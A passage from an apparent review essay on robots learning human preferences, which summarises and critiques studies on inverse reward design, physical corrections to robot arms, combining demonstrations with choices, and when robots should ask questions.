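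Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in simulation. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. The cautious robot drove into lava less often than the literal one. It also did better when lava gave a reading like a target's on one of its two sensors, because it headed for places where both sensors' readings matched a target.

In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements for each square of the map, but it still avoided lava. Every method did worse when software first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the software sometimes labelled lava as a target. A tidying robot could have the same trouble if its vision system labelled a child's drawing as waste paper.

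The researchers picked the objectives themselves or generated them at random, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method copes with objectives that ordinary people write. The Hungry-Thirsty experiment gives some reason for hope, because some of its reward functions failed only in placements that the people who wrote them may never have seen. A robot that knew which placements the person had seen would have had good reason to be careful in the others. However, the method assumes that people make random mistakes, and most people in that experiment shared the same misunderstanding.

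A robot can also be too cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold just as it would avoid lava, and they suggest that it should ask its designer about such cases. A tidying robot that avoided everything new would be little use after a birthday party, when many of the things to put away are new.

Designers can specify some requirements directly and let the robot infer the rest. *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints* (2024) assumes that designers already know the hard constraints, and uses people's feedback to learn only the softer preferences, which vary between users and over time.

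### A push on the robot's arm

People who work beside a robot arm can correct it by pushing it. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studies what happens when the reason for the push isn't one of the factors the robot considers. In the paper's example, a woman pushes the arm away because it is too close to her. The robot doesn't consider distance from people, but the push also brings the arm nearer the table, so the robot infers that she wants the arm to stay low. It then keeps the arm closer to the table.

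Their remedy is to check how efficient the push was. Somebody who wanted the arm lower would have pushed straight down, so a mostly sideways push was probably about something else. The robot calculates

efficiency = *k* ÷ (2 × (effort used − least effort needed))

where *k* is the number of joints it can move, seven in this case, and effort is measured by the square of the turning force on the joints. Suppose, in invented units, that lowering the cup by a certain amount takes at least 4 units of effort. A downward push that uses 5 units scores 7 ÷ 2, or 3.5. A sideways push that lowers the cup just as much but uses 20 units scores 7 ÷ 32, or about 0.2. The robot compares the score with earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew. The less likely it is that the push concerned something on its list, the less it changes its objective.

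Twelve people tried the method on a real arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. Each person used both the cautious robot and one that learned from every push. In half the tasks, the fault they had to correct was on the robot's list. The cautious robot's movements were significantly closer to the ones the researchers had asked for when the fault wasn't on the list, but there was no significant difference when it was. People also reported less unwanted learning with the cautious robot, but they didn't rate it significantly higher for doing the task or understanding what they wanted.

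These ratings make sense because the remedy only prevents the robot from learning something false. The robot's arm would still be too close to the woman in the example. If the efficiency score is low, that would be a good time for the robot to ask why she pushed it.

### Choosing between two movements

Demonstrating a movement with a robot arm is difficult. Choosing between two movements is easier, but each choice provides little information. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, used a demonstration to narrow down the possible weights and then asked people to choose between pairs of movements. The choices also avoid the problem in the driving study, because people judge how the robot moves instead of showing how they would move.

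In simulations, one demonstration followed by 10 choices was about as accurate as 30 choices alone in a driving task, 35 in Lunar Lander and 20 with a robot arm. With the arm, where good demonstrations were harder to give, three demonstrations led to worse results than one. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) later argued, with a proof, that collecting demonstrations before choices is the most efficient order.

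Fifteen people then trained a real robot arm to reach a target, avoid a block and stay low. Each trained it once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 choices. The researchers had picked these amounts so that a simulated person would do about equally well with both. Most participants preferred the combined system. The reported p-value of 0.0201 is what a 12 to 3 split would give. The result was equally strong when they judged which robot had done the task better.

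Much of the advantage probably came from how hard the demonstrations were to give. People had to steer the arm with a keyboard, and several complained about it. After training on demonstrations alone, the arm often didn't reach for the target, because it had learned to avoid the block too strongly and the block was closer in one of the tests. A home robot that watches people use their own hands would have better demonstrations.

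Participants didn't find the combined system significantly easier to use. The software took about 45 seconds to prepare each pair of movements, so making 15 choices involved about 11 minutes of waiting. Nobody trained the real arm with choices alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether people needed to give a demonstration.

### When to ask

KnowNo, a method introduced in 2023, gives robots a rule for deciding when to ask for help. As Aliasghari and Nejat (2026) explain in *PARAssist*, a language model lists possible actions from a description of the scene, and a statistical technique called conformal prediction narrows the list. Suppose the user wants the right action to stay on the list 90 per cent of the time. The robot checks how confident the model was in the right action on past tasks with known answers. If that confidence was at least 15 per cent in nine tasks out of ten, the robot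 keeps every new option that reaches 15 per cent. It acts if only one option is left and asks if there are several.

The 90 per cent figure holds only if the new tasks resemble the old ones, which is doubtful for one family's habits. The rule also ignores how much a mistake would matter, so a robot could ask which of two clean mugs to use as readily as it asks whether to throw away a drawing.

Timing matters too. Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *EgoAsk*, tested a system in which people wear smart glasses that share their view with a robot. When somebody drinks from a cup, for example, the robot can ask what they usually drink from it. Eighteen people put away three sets of five objects in a laboratory furnished like a home, and taught the robot in a different way each time:

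| Average rating, from 1 (low) to 7 (high) | Person decides what to teach | Robot asks afterwards | Robot asks during the chore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort of working out what the robot still needs to know | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Need to recall how they had handled an object | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |
| People who ranked it first | 2 | 5 | 11 |

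Questions clearly helped people work out what to teach. One participant said they would not have thought to mention what a laptop was for. It was less certain that the three methods differed in how much they interrupted people, because the test across all three wasn't significant. Some people preferred to be asked questions during the chore despite the interruption, while others wanted to finish first and answer in comfort.

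When the robot didn't ask about something, one person also couldn't tell whether that thing was unimportant or the robot had overlooked it. Another complained that the robot said it had remembered an answer without saying what it had remembered.

The study measured how participants felt about teaching the robot, but didn't test whether the robot was more helpful afterwards. The researchers also supplied the objects and asked participants to treat them as their own, so participants may have invented some of the habits they described on the spot.

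The study also did not measure how tired people would become over weeks of questions. Its robot could ask up to three questions about each object and no more than 15 in a round, which was followed by a ten-minute rest. In a home with 300 objects, the robot could ask 900 questions, which would take the owner two and a half hours to answer at ten seconds each. Tired people may also answer less consistently, and a robot that assumed a constant β would then trust their later answers too much.

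### Vague requests

A robot can ask fewer questions if it makes a good guess first. PARAssist, a system built by Aliasghari and Nejat, watches which tasks a person does themselves and which they ask a robot to do. It rates the demands of each task, such as bending, reaching or lifting, and learns which demands the person tends to hand over. When the person makes a vague request, PARAssist lists possible tasks and scores each one by multiplying how well it fits the situation by how likely the person is to want help with it.

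In three simulated households, the researchers gave the system videos of a person doing chores, along with eight clear requests for help. The person then said "help me with the laundry". A good suggestion was to fetch clothes from the top of the dryer if the person usually asked for help with high places, or to pick up a sock if they avoided bending. In 29 of 30 trials, at least one of the system's top two suggestions suited both the laundry and the person. When the researchers removed the system's score for personal preference, neither suggestion involved the kind of help the person usually wanted in 7 of 10 trials in one household and 6 of 10 in another.

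This is a useful way to learn from behaviour because it doesn't assume that people want a robot to do whatever they do. But people sometimes do a job themselves only because the robot is busy. The videos were also staged to make the person's habits perfectly clear, and the researchers judged the suggestions. The best version took about a minute to respond, which is a long wait during a household chore. A faster version took 20 to 24 seconds and succeeded in 25 of 30 trials.

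### Corrections through somebody else

An owner may know what they want without knowing what the robot can do. In *Pack It My Way* (2026), Kotapati, Gao and Lin compared relaying people's corrections through a human expert, who steered the robot's arm by remote control, with relaying them through a voice agent, which turned a spoken correction into a position. Twelve people watched the robot put an object in a container and then corrected it in both ways, for preferences about protecting a fragile object, packing tightly or loosely, and keeping related things together.

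People used fewer words with the voice agent than with the expert, and the difference was significant for two of the three criteria. For packing density and grouping, the corrected positions were equally good to within 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers couldn't show this for protection, where a mistake at home could break something. Eight of the 12 participants found the agent and the expert equally easy to use, but five thought the expert was more reliable and three thought the agent was.

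The robot then had to apply each correction after someone had rearranged the other objects. Grouping became significantly worse with the voice agent. The system had stored "group it with Object 2" as a distance and direction, without the reason for the instruction. A tidying robot could make the same mistake if it recorded that the car keys go 20 centimetres left of the lamp, when the owner wants them by the door.

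The voice agent understood only a short list of commands, and participants had a card showing how to phrase each one. Modern language models could accept much freer speech, but the robot would still have to store the reason along with the position.

### Goals that change during a conversation

*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) extends assistance games to goals that people put into words and revise as they talk. For example, someone may ask for cake ingredients, then say they want a vanilla cake for 12, then remember that it must be dairy-free. A language model adds possible goals to a list and removes ones that no longer fit. In one version, it ranks them by comparing sets of goals two at a time. The agent then acts on the most likely goals or asks about the others.

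The researchers compared the new method with agents that used either the whole conversation or a summary of it, in shopping, programming and a simulated household. In each area, at least one version of the new method did the task as well as or better than both alternatives, at a slightly higher cost. The researchers used language models to simulate the users and score the results. In a small check, human raters ranked the methods similarly, with a correlation of 0.85 for the household tasks covered.

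A separate test showed that the system, like Bobu and colleagues' robot arm, could weigh explanations well only if the right one was among its options. The model had to rank possible answers to 30 multiple-choice questions. When the options included the right answer, comparing them in pairs put it first every time, while simpler ways of asking the model succeeded 56 to 63 per cent of the time. When the model had to generate the options itself, comparing pairs succeeded only 33 per cent of the time, about the same as the other methods.

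### Questions that change the answer

Dialogue can also help people decide what they mean. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) asked 21 people to define respectful behaviour for a simulated apple picker. Each person looked at a few examples and explained whether each one was respectful. A language model then guessed which considerations the person was using, suggested others, and asked whether they mattered. Nine more people did the same for a self-driving car that had to choose between harming different groups.

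Afterwards, each person judged 50 new situations, and a language model tried to predict some of those judgements from the conversation. It was right 68 per cent of the time for the apple picker, compared with 59 per cent for a similar system without the reflective questions. For the car, the figures were 65 and 53 per cent. Guessing would give about 50 per cent.

Some participants changed their definition of respect after reading the model's suggestions. This may be an improvement, and *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024) cites consumer research in which reflection made people's reports of their preferences more accurate. But it also complicates the comparison, because people judged the 50 situations after the dialogue, and the system that recorded the dialogue may have predicted preferences it had helped to create. This is the same difficulty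 with constructed preferences as before, and here the robot's maker chooses the suggestions that may shape them.

Reflection wasn't always the best use of people's time either. The conversations about the car took 18 minutes on average. Judging 30 situations would have taken about seven minutes at the pace people worked, and a small neural network trained on 30 of a person's judgements was right 79 per cent of the time. For the apple picker, a similar network was right only 59 per cent of the time, so the conversation was worth the extra time. The car problem was easier for the network partly because each situation was given to it as a list of 26 numbers.

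### Comparisons that nobody has made

Palan and colleagues' experiment is still the clearest evidence from human participants that combining sources works better than using one, but it compared the combination only with demonstrations. The participants already knew that the arm should reach the target, avoid the block and stay low. They could not type in those three aims and adjust the weights after seeing the result, which is how designers usually work.

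The newer household studies have similar gaps. Hu and colleagues compared three ways of getting information from people, but all three involved people telling the robot things, so they didn't test how much it could have learned by watching. Kotapati and colleagues compared two ways of correcting a robot, but didn't compare either with instructing it before it started. Aliasghari and Nejat removed parts of their system to see what each contributed. This is good evidence that the parts work together, but they didn't compare the system with a robot that just asked "Which part of the laundry?", which takes a few seconds and which the owner can already answer.

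A fair test would give every method the same amount of the owner's time, including time spent waiting and correcting mistakes, and then count how often the robot did what the owner wanted. It would also need to be in the owner's home, with their own belongings. ThermoCoach came closest, by observing people and then letting them edit its suggestions, but it was tested in only a few homes and controlled only a thermostat.
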